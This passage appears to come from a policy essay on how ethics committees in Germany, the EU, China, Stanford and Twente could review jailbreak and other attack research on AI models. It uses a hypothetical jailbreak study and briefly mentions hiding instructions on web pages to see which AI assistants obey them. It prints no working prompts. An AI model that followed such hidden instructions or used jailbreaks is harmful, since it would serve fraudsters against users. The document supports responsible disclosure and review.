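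A provider could achieve more by contacting the team. It could ask for the prompts, confirm that they work, and offer to restore the account and pay a bounty if the team delays publication until there is a fix. A safe harbour could give the team a selfish reason to disclose, because it normally requires researchers to report a flaw before they publish it.

The method works on models from several companies, so a report to one of them protects only its own customers unless that company passes the report on to its competitors. Longpre and colleagues suggested in a later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), that researchers should be able to send a standard report to every developer a flaw may affect. Without such a system, the team has to write to each company itself and should wait for the slowest one to respond.

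If the team refuses to wait, the providers can do little about the paper. They could threaten legal action over the breach of terms, but this would draw attention to the jailbreak and discourage other researchers from reporting theirs. Their remaining option is to download the code and prompts once they are online and try to block the method before too many customers have used it.

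## Review systems in Germany, the European Union and China that reach beyond human subjects

The Common Rule requires review of studies with human subjects, and the US biology policy requires review of studies that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Germany, the European Union and China use broader criteria. In all three, a committee can review a study because other people might misuse its results or because it might harm society, even if the study has no participants and doesn't involve biology. A team that wants to look for jailbreaks could therefore have a committee review its plans before it starts.

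### Germany: advice from local committees

The German system grew out of an international debate over whether scientists should do experiments like those in 2011 on how H5N1 bird flu viruses spread. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, published general recommendations on risky research in 2014 and set up a Joint Committee to promote them. The committee's members come from several disciplines, and according to the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*, one works on the theory of machine learning.

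The two organisations preferred self-regulation to new laws because research methods keep changing and nobody can reliably predict how people will use the results. The German constitution also guarantees freedom of research. ATHENE's *Research and Knowledge Security*, guidance from a German cybersecurity research centre, explains that any restriction on that freedom has to protect another constitutional right or interest and be proportionate to the risk.

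The Joint Committee leaves individual projects to local committees for ethics in security-relevant research. At least 122 of these committees or comparable bodies advise more than 300 institutions, according to the Joint Committee's fifth progress report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024).

Research is "security-relevant" if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that other people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage would be significant. This definition covers research in almost any discipline, including work done only on computers. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert mention security researchers who write harmful software or break encryption to improve protection.

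Under the Joint Committee's model statutes, researchers "should seek advice" before they start a project with significant risks of this kind. The committee gives an opinion, and the researchers normally decide what to do with it. Institutions can set stricter rules. At Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre, scientists must consult the committee about security-relevant projects, the office that handles outside funding makes sure they do, and the executive board makes the final decision. The federal research ministry has also told applicants to some of its bioeconomy and quantum technology programmes to involve their local committee beforehand if their projects carry a risk of misuse.

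The Joint Committee's guiding questions for local committees suit attack research well. Committees should consider whether the risk is new or could also arise from work that is already public, what skills and equipment a person would need to misuse the findings, whether countermeasures exist, and what harm could come from not doing the research. They can ask to see a project again when its risks are easier to judge, and can suggest changes to the publication. A committee could therefore approve a search for jailbreaks and review the project again once the team had found one.

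#### Few cases, and hardly any from computer science

In four surveys, local committees reported 124 cases from 2016 to 2023, or about one per committee. Nine received entirely negative opinions. The true number of cases is higher, because only about half of the contact persons answered the latest survey. But of the 59 committees at institutions that answered, only 11 reported any cases for 2022 and 2023.

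Those 11 committees advised on at least 30 projects. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. The contact persons named no subject for the other 15. None of the cases that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe from those years was an attack on an AI system. Their AI examples come from published research. In one, software that predicts whether drug candidates are toxic identified thousands of potential chemical weapons within hours. Members of the Joint Committee tried out their guiding questions on this study in a simulated consultation.

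The committees found at least seven of the 30 projects unobjectionable and approved eleven on conditions. Some conditions concerned publication. For example, researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens had to bring risky results back to the committee before publishing them. The two projects that committees rejected outright were an arms project and one with Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military.

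The small number of cases may mean that dangerous research is rare in universities, as the Joint Committee believes, or that researchers do not know where to go. On average, the contact persons rated their own committee's visibility at less than 50%, and a quarter rated it below 30%. Many committees are hard to find with a web search. Some lose experience whenever the university's vice-president for research changes, because the vice-president often chairs the committee.

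Technical expertise also varies. Some universities extended the remit of an existing ethics committee, whose forms may still deal mostly with the welfare of test subjects. The informatics department at the University of Hamburg has its own ethics committee, and its questionnaire covers general misuse and military use. Such a committee is much better able to judge research on jailbreaks. Other committees would have to bring in an expert, and they often already handle export controls, data protection and foreign partnerships.

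At a German university, the team with the invented jailbreak should have asked its committee for advice before starting the study. The prompts fit the definition of research of concern quite well, because anyone can copy them and use them to defraud people without special skills. A competent committee would probably let the study go ahead and ask to see the results. It could advise the team to notify the companies and withhold the prompts until there was a fix. Unless the university had made this advice binding, the team could still publish everything. The researchers may well never have heard of the committee.

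### The European Union: conditions attached to grants

All applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, must fill in a table of ethical issues as part of the programme's ethics review. Anyone who answers "yes" to a question must also write a self-assessment. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains what to put in it.

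The first question on AI is whether the project will develop, deploy or use an AI-based system, as every jailbreak study does. A later question is whether the system could harm society or the environment through its intended applications or "plausible alternative uses", which covers misuse by other people. Applicants who answer "yes" must justify the need for the technology, assess the risks and describe how they will reduce them.

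The other AI questions mostly assume that applicants are building something for users. Applicants must explain, for example, how people will know that they are dealing with AI and how the design will avoid bias. A team that only attacks other people's models would have little to write. The guide is also out of date, as it describes the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as a proposal awaiting adoption. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a March 2026 presentation on the programme's rules, still referred applicants to this version.

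#### Who checks, and what they can require

The Commission has ethics experts screen the proposals that stand a chance of funding. According to slides from the European Commission (2022), two experts read each proposal in full, as well as its self-assessment. They clear it, clear it on conditions, or, if the issues are serious or complex, send it to at least four external experts for a full assessment. This all happens before anyone signs the grant agreement.

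The experts can require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser or board and can schedule checks while it runs. After a full assessment, they can also add specific requirements to the grant agreement. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) notes that a proposal can fail on ethical grounds only after a second assessment. The researchers must also follow their own self-assessment, because it becomes part of the agreement, and should tell the Commission if substantial new ethical issues arise.

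In the programme's first years, about 90% of funded projects had full clearance, with no conditions, and nearly all the rest had conditional clearance. Under the previous programme, experts wrote requirements for many ordinary issues. Now they usually flag such issues and leave the researchers to deal with them, which saves time but relies more on the researchers' judgment.

Horizon Europe also has a broader concept of a research participant than the Common Rule does. Fernandez-Ranada includes anyone the research may influence, manipulate or direct, and lists deception that could harm participants among the serious issues that call for a full assessment. The Linux maintainers would clearly have qualified as participants, whether or not their replies counted as information about them.

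#### Two tables for misuse

According to the European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), applicants have to divide possible misuse between two tables. Research that criminals or terrorists could adapt goes in the security table, which leads to a separate security screening. Research open to other misuse, such as work on surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties, goes in the ethics table.

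One example in the guidance closely resembles attack research on AI. A team looks for weaknesses in security at certain airports so that the airports can fix them, but someone else could use the findings to plan an attack. For risky projects, the guidance suggests precautions such as publishing only part of the results, classifying some documents and using dummy data. If researchers break the resulting obligations, the Commission can reduce or end the grant.

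The division between security and ethics is awkward for a jailbreak because the same prompt may get a model to write both scam letters, which help criminals, and misleading political messages, which damage public debate. Applicants can fill in both tables, but each group of reviewers may then expect the other to deal with the risks of publishing the prompts.

If the invented study were part of a Horizon Europe project, the applicants would have to answer "yes" to the first AI question and declare in the security table that criminals could use the results. Reviewers could require a plan for telling companies about any jailbreak and for limiting what the team publishes. But in a proposal written long before the experiments, the applicants might promise only to "evaluate the robustness of language models", which sounds harmless. If the team later discovered a jailbreak, it would have to recognise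 the discovery as a new issue and report it. If the team paid for its accounts with other money, Horizon Europe would not review the study.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act applies whether or not a project has EU funding, but Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

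These exemptions keep product rules from slowing down science, which is reasonable. They also let a university build an automated jailbreaking tool or an attack agent purely for its own experiments without the Act requiring it to assess what others could do with it.

The exception for real-world testing protects outsiders less than its name suggests. The Act's detailed rules on such tests concern developers who want to try out high-risk products, such as software for selecting job applicants, before selling them. These rules would hardly apply to a researcher who hides instructions on a public web page to see whose AI assistant follows them.

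A jailbreak study of commercial models fits neither exemption, because the models are already on the market and their makers did not build them solely for research. But this makes little difference, since the Act has no procedure for reviewing a study of someone else's model. The Act does require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not require an ethics review of this attack research.

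### China: compulsory review of AI projects

China's general rules on the ethics review of science and technology took effect on a trial basis in December 2023. Under these rules, institutions review their own projects, and outside experts re-examine those on a high-risk list, which included some AI work from the beginning. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes this process and includes an unofficial translation of newer rules for AI.

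The government began a public consultation on separate measures for AI in August 2025. It adopted them on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), and announced them on April 3. They are in force on a trial basis, and the general rules still apply to anything the AI measures do not cover.

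The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, companies and other organisations that do AI work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre.

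Before a project starts, the person in charge must submit an application that describes the algorithms, data and testing methods, assesses the risks and includes an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse it, and must give reasons for a refusal. The applicant then has three working days to appeal to the same committee. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.

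Three kinds of AI development also need re-examination by experts whom the government organises:

- systems that combine people and machines and have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

These are the same broad areas as in the 2023 rules. The experts have another 30 days to give their opinion. A project may not need their review if it already has to meet ethical requirements under another approval or registration scheme, such as the one for generative AI services. An autonomous hacking agent might fall under the third item if officials interpret that item broadly, but the list probably wouldn't cover an ordinary jailbreak study.

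After approving a project, the committee must review it again at least once a year, or every six months if the project is on the list, and it can suspend or stop the work. Violations can lead to penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

#### Criteria for builders and for the state

The review criteria were clearly designed with AI products in mind. Committees consider whether a system is fair, robust, explainable and under its users' control, whether its records let people trace what happened, and whether it protects privacy. For a jailbreak study, the most useful criterion is whether the risks are reasonable relative to the benefits. Applicants must assess the risks of the "expected application" of their technology. That phrase is narrower than the "plausible alternative uses" in the EU form, and a researcher could argue that fraud is not an expected application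 of a jailbreak. No criterion specifically covers publishing dangerous results.

The Chinese government also has aims that researchers elsewhere might not consider ethics. CSET, an American research centre, translated the 2025 draft into English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's summary, the committees are to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final version keeps public order as a reason for review and public opinion as a reason for re-examination.

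This could affect attack research. If a team tested whether a jailbreak gets a Chinese chatbot to discuss a forbidden political subject, a Chinese committee might well consider that discussion the main risk of the study, though in most countries it would be one of the less harmful things to make a model do. The power to stop research before it begins can protect a government from embarrassment as well as the public from fraud.

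There is little evidence so far of how committees use these powers. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme to work out how to carry out the reviews, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. The pilot runs in provincial-level regions that host national zones for AI innovation.

If the invented study took place at a Chinese university, the team would probably have to apply to a committee before sending the first prompt, because a general jailbreak could plausibly threaten public order. The committee could refuse permission, or require the team to notify the companies and keep the prompts private. But if it treated the study as a routine robustness test, it might approve it quickly and not review it again for up to a year, by which time the prompts could be online.

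### How the three systems compare

The table applies the five questions from the start to each system.

| | Germany | Horizon Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a study to review? | A significant risk that others will misuse the results, if the researchers ask for advice | An application for EU funding | AI work that may pose ethical risks, whoever pays for it |
| When? | Before the project, with a possible second look before publication | Before the grant agreement, with possible checks later | Before the project, then at least once a year |
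| With what expertise? | Varies by institution; committees can call in specialists | Ethics experts, with a larger panel for serious cases | Committees must include experts in AI, ethics and law |
| With what power? | Usually advice only | Conditions on the grant, or no grant | Approval, required changes, refusal or suspension |
| Are decisions public? | Only in brief, anonymous summaries | Applicants receive a report | Institutions report to the government; no duty to publish decisions |

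All three systems rely on researchers to describe the risks of their own work, and researchers tend to miss some. In proposals to the EU's previous programme from 2016 to 2019, ethics experts identified twice as many issues as the applicants had. Horizon Europe protects best against this, because experts read every proposal that is likely to get money, regardless of which issues the applicants declared. A German committee usually sees only the projects that somebody brings to it. Chinese project leaders also have to submit their own projects for review, but they risk penalties if they don't, and the measures call for channels for other people to report violations.

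Delay seems manageable. German committees take between one week and three months, and a Chinese committee's 30 days would be tolerable for most studies of AI models. Horizon Europe reviews proposals while the applicants are waiting for their grant anyway. If a team finds a jailbreak after the review, the German practice of asking researchers to return before publication works better than a yearly check, because an attack paper can go from first experiment to preprint in a few months.

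Germany's committees could become much more useful without new legislation. Universities could require researchers to consult a committee about certain kinds of attack research, as Jülich does for security-relevant projects. Universities with too few cases to justify their own specialist committee could share one. Fifteen Bavarian universities already run a joint ethics committee that covers security-relevant research. A shared committee would see more cases and might also be less inclined to protect any one university's reputation.

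China's measures also require people who attack AI without belonging to an institution to have a service centre review their project. That rule would be hard to enforce against someone who looks for jailbreaks at home and posts them under a false name.

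## Trials of ethics review before a project starts

At a few universities, people outside the research team examine computing projects while the researchers can still change them. Horizon Europe does the same for its grants on a larger scale. Some of the university schemes have run for years, while others are only proposals.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a panel of academics that looks for risks to society rather than risks to participants. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain that the university's ethics board does not review most AI research because researchers are studying algorithms rather than people. The ESR has no legal authority, so its founders arranged for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to withhold each grant until the team has completed the review.

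The procedure has five steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of all proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal. One knows the broad field and the other comes from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
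4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects at once and asks other teams to respond.
5. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which keeps the final decision. The panel can advise against funding but treats this as a last resort.

According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks, and they put their commitments in writing.

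Early applicants at Stanford tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Researchers who publish papers on attack agents do much the same when they call their prototype too weak to help real attackers. The Stanford founders therefore added a requirement that teams say what they will do about each risk before they get any money.

The Stanford founders drew on an ethics review programme that Microsoft's research division has had since 2013. That programme considers effects on communities as well as individuals.

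### What the first year showed

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its comments. It eventually supported all 41.

For 26 of the 35 seed grants, panellists raised at least one ethical issue not in the team's statement. Misuse by others, which the study calls dual use, came up in ten of the researchers' statements and in eight of the panel's responses.

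Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the seed grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but among those whom the panel had not asked for a response, 37% would do so only if they had to. The review had influenced their project's design for 58% of respondents. That figure is imprecise because so few people answered. *Ethics and society review*, the published version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

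"Influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence, so the interviews are more informative. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made. One team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another six expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect. The last one thought the panel's advice could have changed the project, but even though the review took place at the funding stage, the team had already collected the data that the advice concerned.

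These results don't show whether the research became safer. The study had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers thought about ethics beforehand. A few researchers had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so they may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues. The survey went only to people whose projects HAI wanted to fund, and nobody followed the projects long enough to see whether anyone misused the results. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The study is still decent evidence that academics will tolerate such a review and that it makes some of them think about ethics. Most of the alternatives have less evidence behind them.

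### How the panel handled misuse

One seed grant was for AI models that interpret images of the earth for environmental purposes. The researchers warned that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to build their own. Jailbreak researchers often make a similar argument about criminals. The panellists replied that naming a possible misuse is not enough by itself, and that the argument relied on an assumption about which data malicious people would prefer. These were good objections, but the panel did not ask the team to answer them.

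The reviewers pressed harder on a project to detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on their staff. In their first statement, the researchers promised only to take privacy seriously. After a meeting, they described how they would protect data but still said little about what would happen once someone sold the technology. They eventually agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project, which might influence other researchers but would not stop an employer from using the technology to spy on staff.

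By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from its organisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of research (Stanford HAI, 2024). Applicants now get a template with example risks and precautions, which many in the first year had asked for. Deliberate misuse has become the second most common risk after bias and arises in 61% of HAI projects. The rise of generative AI may partly explain the increase, but the new template probably also made researchers better at spotting misuse.

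The case in the letter closest to attack research involved software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised from the template's examples that somebody could use the software to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to go further. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. Advocates of early review hope for this kind of outcome, but it depended on the researchers returning voluntarily.

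The letter responded to a 2024 request from the NSF for ideas on building ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its reviews of proposals. The Stanford group suggested asking every applicant how the work could harm society, alongside the existing question about its benefits. Such an NSF requirement would cover far more attack research than one institute's grants can, but the agency had only asked for comments.

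### The questions at Twente

Stanford's panel starts from a general question about society. The ethics committee for computer and information sciences at the University of Twente in the Netherlands asks specifically about security. Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella (2023), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review*, describe the questionnaire that researchers fill in before a study. An opening question asks whether the work involves any cybersecurity or online privacy issues and gives examples such as finding vulnerabilities or experimenting with viruses. The examples are there because inexperienced researchers tend to assume that the answer is no. Anyone who answers yes gets five more questions:

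1. Could the research identify security weaknesses in existing systems?
2. Will it involve experiments on malicious software or real-world attacks?
3. Will it involve outside machines on the internet?
4. Might it accidentally uncover illegal behaviour, or behaviour that puts others at risk?
5. How will the researchers deal with these issues and follow the university's disclosure procedure?

The questions overlap on purpose. A researcher who doesn't expect to discover anything illegal may answer "no" to the fourth, but if they answered "yes" to the third, the reviewer knows to ask again. Together the questions cover nine risks, including damage to working systems, misuse by criminals, missing consent and retaliation against the researcher by a company. The list is short because people treat long forms as an obstacle.

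These questions would have caught some of the cases described earlier. The Minnesota researchers would have had to answer "yes" to the first, regardless of whether they thought their work involved human subjects. Anyone looking for jailbreaks would also have to answer "yes", if they reached that question. But the opening question does not mention AI, and a researcher who thinks of a jailbreak as a clever prompt might not consider it a security vulnerability. Adding "jailbreak" to the examples would fix that.

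The fifth question refers to a procedure for handling what the researchers find. Stanford's review has no such procedure. The researchers contact the maker, propose a publication date and say they are willing to negotiate. If nobody replies, they send reminders after 21 and 60 days. When the deadline passes, typically after 90 days, they may publish even without a fix, but they can also extend the deadline or start with a limited disclosure. A student's supervisor is responsible for the process, and the Dutch national cyber security centre can help with difficult cases.

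When the paper appeared, researchers had been using the procedure for almost a year, and the committee was working with the university's board to make it official policy. The policy would also commit the university to protecting researchers who follow the procedure from legal consequences, which would give them a reason to come forward.

There is little evidence of results. Reidsma and colleagues report that security projects were a small fraction of the committee's cases, most of which involved human subjects. They thought the discussions might have improved the research but said this still needed investigation. They also found that the disclosure procedure did not scale well, since some discoveries affected tens of thousands of systems. The University of Twente's *Jeroen van der Ham-de Vos receives runner-up prize* reports that a jury that later gave the paper a runner-up prize praised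 what it could prevent "if widely adopted".

### Specialists on the staff

Most universities have nobody with the time to run such a procedure. CISPA, a large German research centre for cybersecurity, has employed two philosophers in a research ethics office since July 2024. In an interview by Michely (2026), *Ethical responsibility is an integral part of academic freedom*, they say they advise researchers, train doctoral students and help run the centre's review board. To their knowledge, no other office works only on the ethics of cybersecurity research.

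The philosophers' framework counts the growth of knowledge as a value, alongside well-being, privacy and others. This matters for attack research because a board that counts only harms will find something wrong with every jailbreak. The philosophers admit that their technical understanding is limited, and they do not tell researchers how to resolve an ethical problem. They see their office as a source of help for the scientists, who remain responsible.

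Review boards can also specialise by subject. The Tor Research Safety Board consists of researchers who study Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. It publishes safety guidelines and comments on planned studies when asked. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022), a study of how websites adopt outside services, cites the board as a model for a standing group of expert volunteers who would advise on security and privacy research at the design stage. It also warns that finding experts for the whole field would be a major challenge. A board that covered only attacks on language models would be a more manageable start.

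### Shared boards and pre-registration

In 2024, Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues proposed solving the shortage of experts by connecting existing committees through Federated Ethics Boards, a plan summarised in TU Braunschweig's *Responsible research* (2025). Researchers would send a project to a central office during the design phase. The office would assign it at random to a panel from the participating institutions, taking technical specialisation into account. The panel would help improve the design and then issue a certificate that researchers could show to conferences and funders. A public database would record at least some of the decisions.

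Like the joint Bavarian committee, such a panel would be less tied to one university's interests, and random assignment would make it harder for researchers to seek out a lenient panel. The database would let researchers learn from earlier decisions, but attack researchers would need a way to keep details of a flaw out of it until companies had fixed the flaw.

The certificate is more worrying because a conference reviewer who sees it might stop asking about ethics. A panel that approves a search for jailbreaks has not seen the jailbreak, so its approval does not cover whether to publish the prompts. The certificate should therefore list the decisions the panel examined, and it should expire if the team finds something the plan did not anticipate.

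Pre-registration, a related idea, means that researchers file their plan before they collect any data. It is common in medicine and the social sciences, where it mainly prevents people from changing their hypotheses to fit the results. Hantke and colleagues trace the suggestion to use it in security research to another paper from 2024, and Dirksen's team developed the idea further. A pre-registered attack study could state which systems the team will touch, when it will stop and whom it will tell about a flaw. Reviewers could later compare the plan with what the team did.

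But registering a plan does not require anyone to approve it, so a team could register a reckless one. Registration also suits experiments with a fixed design better than a search for weaknesses, in which researchers use each failed attempt to choose the next. A team could still register its limits and its disclosure plan without predicting its results.

The panels at Stanford and Twente have reviewed real projects, while federated boards and the pre-registration of risky security studies are only proposals. A newer paper, *Pushing the Limits* (2026), proposes that university committees consider the environmental damage done by computing research. One of its authors, Gold, co-chairs the computer science ethics committee at University College London. The boards that Happe and colleagues proposed for AI attack agents would intervene before publication, but not necessarily before the experiment.

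### The example study before a Stanford-style panel

Suppose the team with the invented jailbreak had applied for an HAI grant before starting work. Its proposal would promise to test the safeguards of commercial models, and its statement would have to mention that criminals might use whatever it found. A computer scientist and, say, a political scientist would read both. They would probably ask:

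- Which companies will you tell if the method works, and how soon?
- Who could use the prompts, and which groups would suffer most? Fraud aimed at elderly people is an obvious example.
- Do other researchers need the full code and every prompt to check your result?
- What will you do if a company does not answer or cannot fix the flaw?

The panel could require written answers before supporting the study. The team might promise to notify every affected company, wait an agreed time and give the prompts only to researchers who ask. These commitments would not make the study harder to do, and they are easier to agree to before the team has an exciting result and a conference deadline.

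Before the project started, the panel could not know whether the team would find anything. How much to publish should depend on how many models a jailbreak works on, how much skill it takes to use and whether anyone can fix it, but the panel would have to guess all three because the team would learn them only after it received the funding. The ESR reviews projects again through their annual reports to the funder, but a team can discover and publish a jailbreak between two reports.

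A better condition would be a promise to return to the panel when the attack works, as the chemistry team did voluntarily. HAI could hold back the last part of the grant until then. The panel would need help with this second review, because Bernstein and colleagues list AI, robotics and medical ethics among its members' interests, but not computer security.

### Costs, and what the advocates reply

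Delay is the easiest objection to answer. Stanford's review takes one or two weeks, within a grant process that takes much longer. A second review after the discovery would add time, but the panel could do it while the companies worked on a fix, when a responsible team would be waiting anyway.

Workload is a bigger problem. Every proposal needs two careful readers, and the difficult ones need meetings and several rounds of letters. The Stanford organisers limit the work by reading only the proposals HAI wants to fund. They told the NSF that adding one or two people to an existing scientific panel may take less time than running a separate process. Applicants seem to find a one-page statement bearable. None of those interviewed wanted it to be shorter, but nearly all said they lacked time for a more burdensome process. People who can judge a jailbreak are also scarce, and the security conferences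 already compete for them.

Review might also put off researchers whose work would have protected people. A student who expects trouble from a panel may choose a safer topic, and then a weakness goes unreported until a criminal finds it. Advocates reply that the purpose is to coach researchers rather than block them, and Stanford's record of 41 approvals in 41 cases supports this. However, Bernstein and colleagues concede that panellists naturally slip into the role of critics. The survey could not detect deterrence, because it went only to people who had applied. One medical researcher complained that the panel raised issues without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them, which is usually the hardest part of reviewing attack research.

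Finally, as with the biology policy, a condition on funding does little to constrain jailbreak researchers, because they can pay for their accounts privately or take the idea to a company. The organisers chose the funding stage because it is one of the few times a university has leverage over researchers.

Twente encourages researchers to seek review by offering legal protection, help with contacting companies and a certificate that conferences accept. These would all be useful to an attack researcher, and someone working alone at home has none of them. Universities could offer the same services to independent researchers who submit their plans. Some would accept, especially those who have already had an account closed, but people who want to publish a jailbreak the evening they find it would not.
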